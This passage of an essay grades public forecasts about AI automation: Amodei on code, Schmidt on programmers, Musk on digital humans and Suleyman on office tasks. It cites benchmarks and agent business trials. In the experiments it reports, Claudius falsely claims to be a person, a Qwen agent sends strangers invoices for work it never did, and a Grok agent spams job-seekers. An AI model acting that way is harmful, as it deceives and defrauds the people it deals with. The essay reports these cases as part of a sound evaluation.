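Individual cases are more favorable to Amodei's prediction. When a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option that was causing the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days. On its most open-ended programming tasks, Anthropic puts Claude's success rate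 at 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though Claude again judged the results.

| | 90% of code by September 2025 | Most or all engineering by January 2027, on evidence to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Right for some teams | Not yet: the best score on Real-SWE was 38.8% |
| Reliability | Wrong: programmers still had to review the code | Not yet: agents often failed on company code |
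| Use | Right on some Anthropic teams, wrong for programmers in general | Not yet: Claude led 26% of Anthropic's own research and development |

With about six weeks left, the Davos claim seems unlikely to come true by its last date. It could come true within the "one or two years" Amodei gave Patel, and the stronger models that AI companies have not released may be closer to fulfilling it than the models scored here.

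### Writing code and delivering software

Somebody has to decide what to build before anyone writes the code. Afterwards people review it, test it with the rest of the system, release it and fix what breaks. If AI speeds up only the writing, the other steps soon limit how much faster the whole process can go.

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If writing takes a fraction p of the total time, and AI makes it s times faster, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

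1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and AI makes that part ten times faster, the whole job becomes only about 1.6 times faster, because 1/(0.6 + 0.04) ≈ 1.6. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the job would be only about 1.7 times faster.

Anthropic's own figures show this gap. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 staff on its research teams, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was lower. By August it still did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Human review of the new code had become a bottleneck.

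Patel asked Amodei why, if AI was writing so much code, there was no "renaissance of software". Anthropic's figures suggest that the gap he described is real. Amodei answered that companies need time to change their permissions, rewrite old systems and get approval from their lawyers. That may well explain some of the delay at large companies, but it doesn't explain the gap at Anthropic, whose staff already used Claude for most of their code.

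AI can still be useful to programmers. Anthropic reports that Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026, which made one kind of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But a company where AI writes 90% of the code still needs far more than a tenth of its programmers.

### Schmidt and the programmers' jobs

In April 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted that AI would replace most programmers within a year, or by April 2026. Employment figures are a fair test of his prediction because it was about replacing programmers, whereas Amodei's was about who writes the code.

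If most programmers had been replaced, programming employment would have fallen by more than half, unless companies had also created a great many new programming jobs. No such fall occurred. Tech Newsday cites a Stanford study, published before Schmidt's deadline, which found that entry-level software employment had fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, while demand for experienced engineers held steady. If a quarter of programmers were at entry level, that would be a fall of about 5% overall. Todd found no large effect of AI on general employment by October 2026.

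Schmidt was therefore wrong about use, with a delay factor of at least 1.7 by December 2026. He was also wrong about capability and reliability, because an AI that could replace most programmers in April 2026 would have scored far higher than 38.8% on Real-SWE that September. But Todd notes that in July 2025 Schmidt was one of the few people to foresee how quickly AI would start solving open problems in mathematics.

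The fall in entry-level jobs still hurts people trying to become programmers, and AI may be part of the cause. Companies used to give beginners small, well-described tasks, which are also the tasks agents do best. But the fall began in late 2022, more than two years before Claude Code came out, so coding agents can't explain all of it. Nolan also mentions other factors affecting these jobs. At Anthropic, Cherny's team has kept hiring, but it now mostly looks for generalists, because Claude can fill in the technical details that specialists used to supply.

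## Musk: AI that can do anything a person can do at a computer by the end of 2026

In February 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI, predicted that AI would be able to do anything a person can do at a computer by the end of that year. In March 2025 Amodei had allowed up to four years for the same thing. Musk's prediction is the closest anyone prominent has come to explicitly putting a date on "all digital tasks", which makes it one of the easiest to check.

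### "Digital human emulation"

Musk made the prediction in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Elon Musk*, after the co-host, John Collison, asked what 2026 and 2027 would bring for people who use AI products. Musk said he would be surprised if "digital human emulation has not been solved" by the end of 2026. He explained the term as doing "anything that a human with access to a computer could do".

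"I'd be surprised" is enough to make this a prediction, with a deadline of 31 December 2026, but he gave no probability.

Musk gave the definition somewhat offhandedly, with an "I guess" and a "sort of", but he didn't back away from it. After Collison suggested that he meant a very talented remote worker, Musk described "a human at a computer" as the most that AI can do before it has a robot body. He also said that every AI company would build this, so it's fair to count the prediction as correct if any company did.

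A fair reading of "anything", as of "all", is that AI can do each kind of digital work about as well as someone competent in it.

### Driving a computer like a car

Musk argues for aiming at a digital human by asking what happens "in the limit", a habit he takes from physics. He reasons that without robots, AI can only move electrons around or make people more productive, so the most useful thing it could do is everything a person does at a computer. That's a sensible account of the most AI could do without robots, but it gives no reason to expect AI to do it by the end of 2026.

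Musk planned to copy Tesla's approach to self-driving cars. A Tesla takes in about 1.5 gigabytes of video a second and turns it into about two kilobytes a second of steering and other controls. Musk wanted AI to watch a screen and turn what it sees into mouse movements and key presses. When Patel pointed out that everyone else was also trying new data and new algorithms, Musk joked and declined to reveal more. He said he was fairly sure he knew the path and that it was "just a question of how quickly we go down that path". He gave no figures for that speed, although his deadline depended on it.

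The comparison with driving also leaves out most of what makes office work hard. A self-driving car has done its whole job if it steers and brakes correctly, but someone typing a legal opinion also has to know what to write, which is harder than pressing the keys.

The prediction was tied to a business plan. Patel had asked how xAI, with reported revenue of $1 billion, could keep up with OpenAI at $20 billion and Anthropic at $10 billion. Musk answered that a company with a digital human would have access to "trillions of dollars of revenue". The short deadline made this answer more plausible, because xAI's small revenue would hardly matter if the digital human was months away.

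Musk would start with customer service, which he put at about 1% of the world economy, or close to $1 trillion a year. A company that automates this work normally has to connect its AI to each client's old software, which is slow. An AI that used the screen could skip that step by logging in to the same programs as the client's outsourced staff. It could later do harder jobs, such as designing machine parts and computer chips with the programs engineers already use.

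This deals well with one obstacle that Amodei blamed for slow adoption, the need to rewrite old systems, but it doesn't remove the others. A client would still want to know how often the AI makes mistakes, such as refunding the wrong customer.

### One to two years away since 2024

Musk had set similar deadlines before. In April 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. In June 2025 he expected superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human at anything, in 2025 or 2026. The table also includes his predictions about robots and data centres, which aren't about digital tasks but show how he sets dates.

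| Date said | Prediction | Deadline | Time allowed | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | 21 months | Missed |
| June 2025 | Superintelligence | End of 2026 | 18 months | Not met |
| January 2026 | Robots can do surgeons' jobs and outnumber surgeons | January 2029 | 36 months | Open |
| February 2026 | Digital human emulation | End of 2026 | 11 months | Not met |
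| February 2026 | Space is the cheapest place to run AI | February 2029 | 36 months | Open |
| March 2026 | Launch of Digital Optimus, an agent that uses a computer | September 2026 | 6 months | Missed: still an early test version in late November |

The claim about surgeons comes from a podcast that Fortune reported on. The date for Digital Optimus comes from *Tesla & xAI's Digital Optimus*, a blog post by Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories, so that date is less certain than the others.

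"Smarter than any one human" is vague. By late 2025 the best models outscored experts on science exams such as GPQA, but they failed nearly all the projects on the Remote Labor Index, which ordinary freelancers had completed. The first prediction was therefore wrong if it meant smarter in every area. It is 11 months late so far, a delay factor of at least 1.5 (32 months ÷ 21).

Musk has predicted human-level or better AI three times, each time saying it was roughly one to two years away. A deadline that close can be postponed whenever it arrives. The first was the end of 2025, and by the time it passed he had already replaced it with the end of 2026.

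Musk's record is somewhat better than it looks, because his deadline has moved back more slowly than time has passed. In the 22 months between April 2024 and February 2026, it moved back by 12 months, so the time remaining fell from 21 months to 11. His three claims also differ, and doing the work of a person at a computer is a lower bar than being smarter than every human at everything.

Musk made the February prediction about five weeks after his first deadline had passed, and allowed about half as much time as he had in 2024. Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something new, but a missed deadline is normally a reason to allow more time, or at least to sound less sure.

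### Macrohard becomes Digital Optimus

Musk's own attempt at a digital human was Macrohard, a project named as a joke about Microsoft. The idea was that enough AI agents could do everything a software company does if its products are all digital. The project seems to have been in trouble early on. Particle.news' *Musk Unveils TeslaxAI ‘Macrohard’ Project Pairing Grok With Real‑Time Digital Agent* cites an earlier Business Insider report that xAI's version had stalled after several of its leaders left.

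In March 2026, a month after the interview, Musk presented it again as a joint project of xAI and Tesla, under the second name Digital Optimus (Optimus is Tesla's humanoid robot). A fast Tesla model handles the last five seconds of screen video along with the mouse and keyboard, while Grok, xAI's large language model, decides what to do overall. Musk compared Grok to a much more sophisticated version of turn-by-turn navigation, according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Unveils Digital Optimus* (2026).

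The fast part runs on AI4, the chip in Tesla's cars. 瓦砾村夫's *马斯克：特斯拉AI在AI4芯片上可以打到暗黑破坏神折磨II了* (2026) describes the eventual aim as an agent that can operate any computer software, possibly running in a parked car to do office work while the owner is away.

Meanwhile, Musk's AI business released more ordinary agents. Grok Bot, launched on 11 August, gives each agent its own computer in the cloud so it can work around the clock. Sina's *Grok Bot数字同事上线* (2026) describes it as an early test for people on certain paid plans. Another product, Grok Computer, can use files and a command line to write code and fix its own errors, according to InternetUA's *Як Grok Bot виконує завдання після вимкнення комп’ютера* (2026). Users can also save a routine and rerun it with one command, including in outside services such as Gmail.

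Grok Bot had more than 400,000 users within a month, according to company figures in Emarat Al Youm's *وكيل الذكاء الاصطناعي «جروك بوت» يتجاوز 400 ألف مستخدم* (2026). That's a decent start, but OpenAI's two work agents had ten million weekly users in July. User counts also don't show how much work the agents finished, or whether anyone had to redo it.

In August SpaceX, which by then owned Musk's AI business, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a maker of AI programming tools. At a meeting with Cursor's staff that month, Musk reportedly said that xAI had "fallen behind". *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) takes the story from The Information, which cited five anonymous insiders. The remark bears more on Musk's business plan than on his prediction, because another company could have built the digital human first.

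### An AI that plays Diablo

Most of the news about Digital Optimus in the autumn was about video games. In October Musk said it could get about halfway through the campaign of the monster-fighting game Diablo and was good at the shooting game Counter-Strike. BriefTea pointed out in *Tesla's Optimus AI plays Counter-Strike and Diablo by watching, says Musk* that he released no video or scores. In November he said it had reached Torment II, one of Diablo IV's hardest difficulty settings.

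At the start of December, Musk's companies livestreamed the system playing Diablo IV under the name Groktimus. The article *刚刚，马斯克AI拿“FSD”直播打《暗黑4》，自动驾驶变自动代打！* (henry, 2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes a level-41 character fighting alongside three human players. The character moved around, used its skills, finished an objective and went back to town to collect the reward.

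Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that Groktimus uses the same technology as the company's cars and robots. It takes in streaming video and produces mouse and keyboard actions, as a person would. Most agents that use a computer take a screenshot, process it, act, and then take another. That is fast enough for filling in a form, but in Diablo the character could die before the model had processed the first screenshot.

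If Groktimus played without help, this was impressive engineering. Slowness is a weakness of office agents too. A system that reacts in a fraction of a second could handle live work, such as operating a program while a customer talks.

But it's not certain that Groktimus played without help. A panel on the screen showed each key press and mouse position, but sceptical viewers pointed out that a simple script or a person could have produced that input. Some Korean viewers thought they saw a human briefly take over. None of this is evidence of cheating, but nobody outside the companies had checked the system. 함's *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (2026) reported that foreign media saw a need for technical verification.

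The stream used the Hard setting, which is far easier than the Torment II that Musk had mentioned twelve days earlier. A new season of the game had just opened, and players start each season with a new character, which could explain the easier setting. Still, the public saw much less than Musk had said the system could do. He had warned beforehand that the stream, with an early test version, might be embarrassing.

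Even if everything on the stream was genuine, it tested very little of what Musk predicted. Groktimus didn't write a report, reconcile an account or deal with a customer. The stream also didn't include a success rate or show how the system would do with a program it had never practised on. A Tesla job advert describes agents that browse the web and use professional programs, but that is only evidence of what the company wants to build.

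Diablo is convenient to practise on because the screen quickly shows whether a monster has died and how much health the player has left, and a failed attempt does no harm. Office work rarely gives such quick and clear feedback. For example, an accountant may not learn for months that an expense went into the wrong category.

Five seconds of video is enough to dodge a monster in a video game, but the median project on the Remote Labor Index took a professional 11.5 hours. Grok would therefore have to keep track of what the client asked for days earlier. Grok also does the system's planning, and office agents have tended to fail at planning and judgement, as they did when they attempted the work of Epoch AI's staff.

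### With 26 days left

The prediction was almost certainly wrong about capability. In early December, the best public AI could match the professional on about two-fifths of the freelance projects. Doing "anything" would require matching the professional on nearly all of them, as well as doing many kinds of work that no benchmark covers. AI companies have better models that they haven't released, but the record on that test rose by about 25 percentage points between July and November, and another rise of that size would bring it only to about 67%.

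Musk's prediction was further off on reliability, because people still had to check AI's work even on tasks it usually got right.

Musk didn't say when employers would start using digital humans, so their actual use matters less in judging his prediction. He implied that they would make money very quickly, since he thought that whoever had one could create one of the world's most valuable companies "overnight". In December 2026, nobody was selling a general replacement for a person at a computer, and employers who used agents mostly used them for parts of jobs.

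The delay factor will probably go above 1 on New Year's Day.

But Musk was right that AI would progress very fast in 2026. The best score on the freelance projects rose about tenfold between the month he spoke and November. People who dismissed his prediction because AI could do so little in February probably expected too little progress over the rest of the year.

### Does "solved" mean finished?

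Musk could reply that a problem is solved once somebody has a method that works, even if applying it everywhere takes years. The Wright brothers solved powered flight in 1903, even though they couldn't carry passengers across the Atlantic.

Musk does seem to use "solved" for problems that still need engineering work. In the same interview he said that Tesla had "solved self-driving", at a time when Tesla owners still had to watch the road and be ready to take over. He also said that nearly all the work of the future would be engineering rather than finding new principles, so he might consider "digital human emulation" solved when only engineering remains.

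If a working method means an AI that can use a computer under supervision, with a fair number of mistakes, Musk's prediction was already true when he made it. OpenAI's Operator could view web pages and click on them in January 2025.

His business plan doesn't fit the loose version of the prediction either. A client can't replace its customer service staff with a method that won't work for a few years. To bring in trillions of dollars, the digital human has to do the work well enough that nobody needs to supervise it.

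An intermediate version of the claim is that by the end of 2026 some company will have a design that needs only more data and computing power to handle every digital task. This could turn out to be true. Scores on tests of computer work have risen quickly without any obvious change in the basic approach. But current agents don't learn a job over months as a new employee does, and they often fail to ask when they're unsure. It isn't clear that more data and computing power will fix either fault, and playing Diablo for an evening doesn't show whether they will.

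But nobody could check that version on 31 December 2026. If AI can do all computer work in 2030, people could then argue about which year's design mattered. Employers and people choosing a career can't learn what to expect by the deadline from a prediction that can be confirmed only years later.

The history of self-driving cars is also a reason to doubt a short deadline. Later in the interview, while asking about household robots, Collison reminded Musk that there had been compelling demonstrations of self-driving cars ten years earlier and that robotaxi services were only now growing. Musk answered that much of the work on cars would carry over to the robots. If AI office workers follow "the Tesla path", as Musk said they would, several years could pass between the first good demonstration and an AI worker that a company can leave unsupervised, although software is easier to copy and update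 than a fleet of cars.

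## Suleyman: most office tasks automated within 12 to 18 months

Musk's business plan assumed that an AI able to do everything a person does at a computer would quickly make a lot of money. Mustafa Suleyman had already proposed using money as the test in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023), which suggested giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform "in a few months".

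### A million dollars from $100,000

A machine passes Alan Turing's 1950 test if it can pass for a human in a typed conversation. Suleyman thought language models had almost passed it, and that passing it revealed little about what they could do. To pass his version, an AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the advertising. A person could approve some of the steps, open the bank account and sign the contracts, but the AI would do the rest.

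Suleyman wrote in July 2023 that something like this "could be as little as two years away", or July 2025. That is hedged, and "as little as" gives only the earliest date. A month earlier, Business Insider had reported that he expected AI to pass within two years, which is firmer, but those are the reporter's words. The forecast is worth checking, though it would be harsh to hold him to it as strictly as if he had written "will".

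Suleyman evidently didn't think AI had passed the test by January 2026. Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, quotes him calling it the next big milestone he was watching for. By then he had added the word "legally" to the test's wording.

It also matters whether "make $1 million" means sales or profit. Suppose the AI spends all its money on stock each month and sells it for 20% more than its total costs. Its total sales pass $1 million after six months, but its $100,000 takes 13 months to grow to $1 million. The January wording, about turning $100,000 into $1 million, fits the second, harder goal.

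Few human shopkeepers could multiply their money by ten in a few months either, so an AI could fail this test and still be very useful in an office. An AI could also pass it once by luck, for example by guessing which toy would sell out at Christmas.

### Claude's office shop

The closest experiments mostly used far less money. In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and answered customers' messages. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

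The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius promised only to keep the request in mind, although six cans cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes at a loss and charged $3 for Coke Zero that staff could get free from the fridge next to the shop. When an employee pointed out that almost all of its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, then brought them back within days. It once claimed to be a person and promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering orders.

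Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Money-losing weeks became rare. Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, which was less helpful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the boss approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

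People still had to approve every purchase, as Suleyman's rules allow, but they also had to rescue the business from bad deals, which breaks his rules. In one case, both agents were ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

The amounts were small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts total sales from its seven vending machines at just over $14,000, before costs. Futurism reports that in another trial, in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, the AI started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The reporters were trying to trick it, as Anthropic's staff had, so ordinary customers would probably have done less damage, although a business on the open web also has to deal with people trying to get things for free.

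### A simulated year of vending

Andon Labs had begun with a simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), in which models ran an imaginary vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each step is easy, but the model has to keep going for a very long time. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs that went wrong, often because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and few recovered. These failures didn't tend to happen when the model's working memory filled up, so a larger memory alone probably wouldn't have prevented them.

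The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives the model $500 and a simulated year. Some suppliers overcharge or swap the goods, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with about $15,500, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5 at about $11,200.

Astra multiplied its money by 31, more than the tenfold gain Suleyman wanted, but it had a whole year and started with very little money, and a single vending machine couldn't put $100,000 to use. A more informative comparison is Andon Labs' estimate, cited by Epoch AI, that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, about four times Astra's result. The best AI score had been rising by $822 a month. At that rate AI would need almost five more years to reach $63,000, although one much better model could shorten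 that considerably.

### Fifteen businesses and one shop with $100,000

At the end of November 2026, Andon Labs began *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test closer to Suleyman's idea because the AI had to sell online to real customers. Three leading models each invented and ran five businesses. Under the rules described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business started with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting, email and a way to take payments. The agents couldn't approach strangers to sell to them. They had to deliver within 24 hours and offer something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

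All 15 businesses lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the sales, mostly of funeral programmes and of energy reports that builders need for permits, but it spent heavily on advertising and lost an average of $203 per business. Google's Gemini 4 Neon lost an average of $256. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but had the smallest average loss, $89, because it spent little.

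Many good human-run businesses lose money in their first three days, so this is weak evidence about what the same agents could do in "a few months". Andon Labs was also stricter than Suleyman about human help. Astra filed 21 requests for human help and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, which a person could have done under Suleyman's rules. Still, a model that earns the most by doing nothing is far from making $1 million.

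An experiment with fewer rules shows why he was right to add "legally". In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. One, running on the Chinese model Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Another, running on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job-seekers' email addresses and spammed them. The researchers cancelled the invoices, but if enough people had paid, the Qwen agent would have had the best results.

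Only one of the experiments used Suleyman's sum of $100,000. In 2026 Andon Labs gave that amount to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, to open and manage a shop in San Francisco. After five months it had $60,000 left, according to a visiting journalist quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The comparison isn't exact because Luna had a physical shop with a lease and human clerks. But its stock, which included board games, random paperbacks and fancy soap dispensers, would probably have sold poorly online too.

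If Suleyman's two years was a forecast, it failed on capability and reliability. In July 2025, when the two years ended, AI could barely manage an office fridge. By December 2026, 41 months had passed instead of 24, so the forecast was 17 months late and the delay factor was at least 1.7. Employers' use of AI is not a fair measure of this forecast, because Suleyman wanted a public discussion, and probably a pause, before anyone released such a system.

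### Two claims to the Financial Times

Suleyman made his prediction about office work in an interview with the *Financial Times* in February 2026. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as expecting "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He then said that most tasks people do at a computer would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", and gave lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people as examples. According to 3DTested, he had just been discussing "artificial capable intelligence", his name for AI that would pass the $1 million test.

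Suleyman's claim about human-level performance is about capability. He gives no separate date for it, but the natural reading is the same 18 months. His claim about automation is stronger in one way, because the AI has to do the work without a person fixing it, and weaker in another, because it covers only "most" tasks. If a model drafted contracts as well as lawyers did, but lawyers still checked every draft, he would be right about performance but wrong about automation.

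Both claims are still open. By early December 2026 about ten of the 18 months had passed, leaving until August 2027.

Some reports overstated the prediction. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, quoted "most, if not all" under a headline about "all white-collar work", and TechSpot described the prediction as being about jobs rather than tasks. TechSpot also reported that Microsoft expected to win a large share of the business market with what Suleyman called "professional-grade AGI". Like Musk, he was predicting the success of something his company hoped to sell. That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to give his confidence less weight than his evidence.

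### "I said tasks"

In June 2026, an interviewer for The Verge's podcast Decoder read Suleyman the February quotation and asked if that was still his timeline. He objected that he had said "tasks", and that this "does not mean jobs" (Decoder transcript, *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*).

He was right about what he had said, and the distinction is real. But by June his examples were more modest. He talked about sending an email, talking to a colleague and putting together slides, and he expected people to keep the work that needs creativity and judgement. His earlier phrase, "most, if not all, professional tasks", surely covers work that needs a lawyer's judgement. Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* treated the interview as a retreat, which seems fair.

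When pressed again on the date, Suleyman didn't repeat it or give a new one. He said people could quibble over whether the change would take a few years, a decade or 20 years. He also said his beliefs hadn't changed in the previous six months, so the February deadline stands.

AI could automate most of a job's tasks but little of its work if those tasks are short. Suppose a marketing manager has ten regular tasks, and six of them, such as answering routine emails and updating a calendar, together take three hours of a 40-hour week. If AI took over those six, it would have automated most of the manager's tasks but only 7.5% of the work. Counting hours avoids this problem and is closer to what people hearing the prediction in February would have understood.

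Suleyman's main argument for fast progress is that more computing power keeps improving AI. Over 15 years, he said, developers had applied about a trillion times more computation to essentially one design, and each tenfold increase still brought steady gains on benchmarks. He expected AI to match people on many more tasks after the next few increases, as it had in programming over the previous six months.

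The interviewer, who has a background in law, doubted that other work would follow programming. A computer can check code by running it, but a lawyer may not learn that a filing was wrong until a judge rejects it. Suleyman replied that good code also takes taste and commercial judgement. He added that nobody can check a conversation automatically either, yet chatbots had reached human level by learning from how people used them.

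That's a good answer to anyone who thinks AI can improve only at work a machine can grade, but it's less convincing for law. Users quickly notice a dull or unhelpful reply, while a client may be happy with a contract for years before a dispute exposes a bad clause. Suleyman cited the daily summary of his messages and documents when the interviewer asked how he measured human-level performance. He found it better than his chief of staff's, but a mistake in such a summary usually does little harm.

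### Lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers

In **accounting**, the best models now meet most of the items on Mercor's checklists. But full automation requires getting a task right every time, and in the repeated trials published earlier in the year, they almost never did.

AI's results in **law** depend heavily on how hard the test is. AI does very well on GDPval but much worse on APEX-Agents, which includes corporate law. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports a top score of just 12% across 11 fields that include law and finance. Its tasks were meant to be at the limit of what AI can do, so the score doesn't show how much of a solicitor's ordinary week AI could handle.

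Andon Labs' 15 businesses provide an unusually direct test of AI **marketing**, because all 12 sales came from Google adverts. Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, while Faisal gives about 4% as typical for businesses run by people. The comparison is rough, since the AI's shops were a few days old and sold odd things, but it uses customers' actual purchases instead of a grader's guess about whether the adverts were good.

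**Project management** is the hardest of the four to test, because so much of it is dealing with people. One example is Luna, the agent running the San Francisco shop, which tracks deliveries, talks to suppliers and instructs its clerks. One clerk called it a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off, but he ignored some of its orders because following them would have left the shop floor unattended. It also kept asking him to pick up a loose coaster that was really an electrical cover built into the floor. He said it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. In Hong's tests at Epoch AI, which include planning research projects, AI also fell below an employee's standard.

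Angelo cites a 2025 report by Thomson Reuters, a company that sells information and software to professionals, which found that lawyers, accountants and auditors were trying AI on specific tasks such as document review and routine analysis. The productivity gains were marginal, similar to the 8.5% saving on routine processing in Choi and Xie's study of accountants.

The Thomson Reuters report and the accounting study both describe weaker models than those of late 2026, and use has surely grown since. But going from 8.5% of routine processing to more than half of all the work in two years would be an enormous change.

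### Layoffs blamed on AI

Angelo also cites Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, which counted about 55,000 cuts related to AI in 2025. That is roughly one for every 3,000 US workers. The count relies on the reasons companies give, so it doesn't measure how many jobs AI destroyed.

The true number of job cuts caused by AI could be above or below 55,000. A company may blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales or overhiring, because investors like to hear that it is becoming more efficient. Another may avoid mentioning AI to prevent a dispute with its staff. Microsoft cut 15,000 workers in 2025 without citing AI, while its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that the company had to "reimagine" its mission for a new era.

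To measure AI's effect on employment, economists have to compare employment in work that AI can do with employment in similar work that it can't. Neither Todd's review nor the survey of executives in four countries found a large effect. Company profits also showed little sign that businesses were saving money by automating office work. Torsten Slok, the chief economist at Apollo Global Management, found that profit margins at big technology companies rose by more than 20% in the last quarter of 2025, while those of a broader index of companies hardly changed. But competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers, so flat margins don't rule out savings.

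Even if these figures were up to date, they could not show whether Suleyman's prediction was right. If AI did most of an accountant's tasks, firms might employ fewer accountants, or they might sell more accounting at a lower price and keep everyone. Pay could fall because the job had become easier, or rise because it was harder to find people for the remaining work. Radiologists' pay rose while AI spread through their departments.

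### What would count by August 2027

Judging the prediction requires looking at the work itself. In the table, "most" means more than half of the tasks, measured in the hours people would need to do them. A task still counts as automated if a person spot-checks the results, since managers also check human staff now and then, but not if a person has to read or repair everything.

| Claim | What would have to be true by August 2027 | In December 2026 |
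|---|---|---|
| Human-level performance on most professional tasks | Graders find AI's work at least as good as a professional's on more than half the tasks, with or without complete instructions | Met on GDPval, but not on the freelance projects (41.3%) or Epoch AI's own work |
| Human-level performance on all of them | The same for every kind of office work, including work with clients and colleagues | Not met |
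| Most tasks fully automated (reliability) | Employers could use more than half of AI's work as it stands | Not met |
| Most tasks fully automated (use) | In law, accounting, project management and marketing, AI does more than half the work, with only spot checks | Not met |

Suleyman has a good chance of being right about performance on "most" tasks. The best score on the freelance projects needs to rise by only nine percentage points to pass 50%, and it rose by about 25 points between July and November. The main doubt is about work with vague instructions, because Epoch AI was still rejecting the models' output. Suleyman's "if not all" claim looks out of reach, since a single kind of office work that AI does badly would make it false.

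Full automation of most tasks is unlikely by August 2027, especially if it means that employers actually hand the work over. Within eight months, law firms and accountants would have to go from trying AI on particular jobs to letting it do most of their work unsupervised, and they are liable for its mistakes. A survey showing that nearly every lawyer uses AI wouldn't prove that this had happened. Time records would be much better evidence. If the prediction is right, a firm that needed 1,000 hours of staff time to close its clients' books in early 2026 should need fewer than 500 for the same work in August 2027, including time spent checking the AI's work.

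## AI 2027: a month-by-month scenario graded by its authors

Suleyman dated only the end result, so people may have to wait until August 2027 to settle his prediction. A forecast that also dates the steps along the way is easier to check. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast of this kind about AI. It tells a month-by-month story that starts in mid-2025 and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In February 2026, two of its authors estimated that the world was moving about 65% as fast as the story, and by July their estimate was about 75%.

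Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. His co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme run by the think tank RAND. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, one of the team wrote a rougher scenario. It predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs, though Kokotajlo and his colleagues concede that it got many things wrong.

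### From errands to superintelligence

The story follows an invented company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. In mid-2025, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses in a spreadsheet. The agents often get these tasks wrong, and few people use them. Coding agents do better, sometimes saving a programmer days of work. By the end of the year, OpenBrain has a model that is good at many things and great at helping with AI research.

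In early 2026, AI automates much of the coding, and in the middle of the year China's government combines the country's AI projects to catch up. The "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. Lifland defined this on a podcast from Lawfare, a legal news site, as AI that programs as well as the best human, but much faster and more cheaply. By about June, AI is improving itself, and superintelligence follows within months.

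In *AI 2027*, AI becomes able to do all digital tasks almost as a side effect. Bricken and Douglas expected companies to collect examples of each kind of office work and train models on them, but in this scenario AI automates AI research first, and the faster research soon produces models that are better than people at nearly everything. The last part of the scenario therefore depends on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. With little uplift, the events of 2027 would take years.

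### The most likely year was not the median

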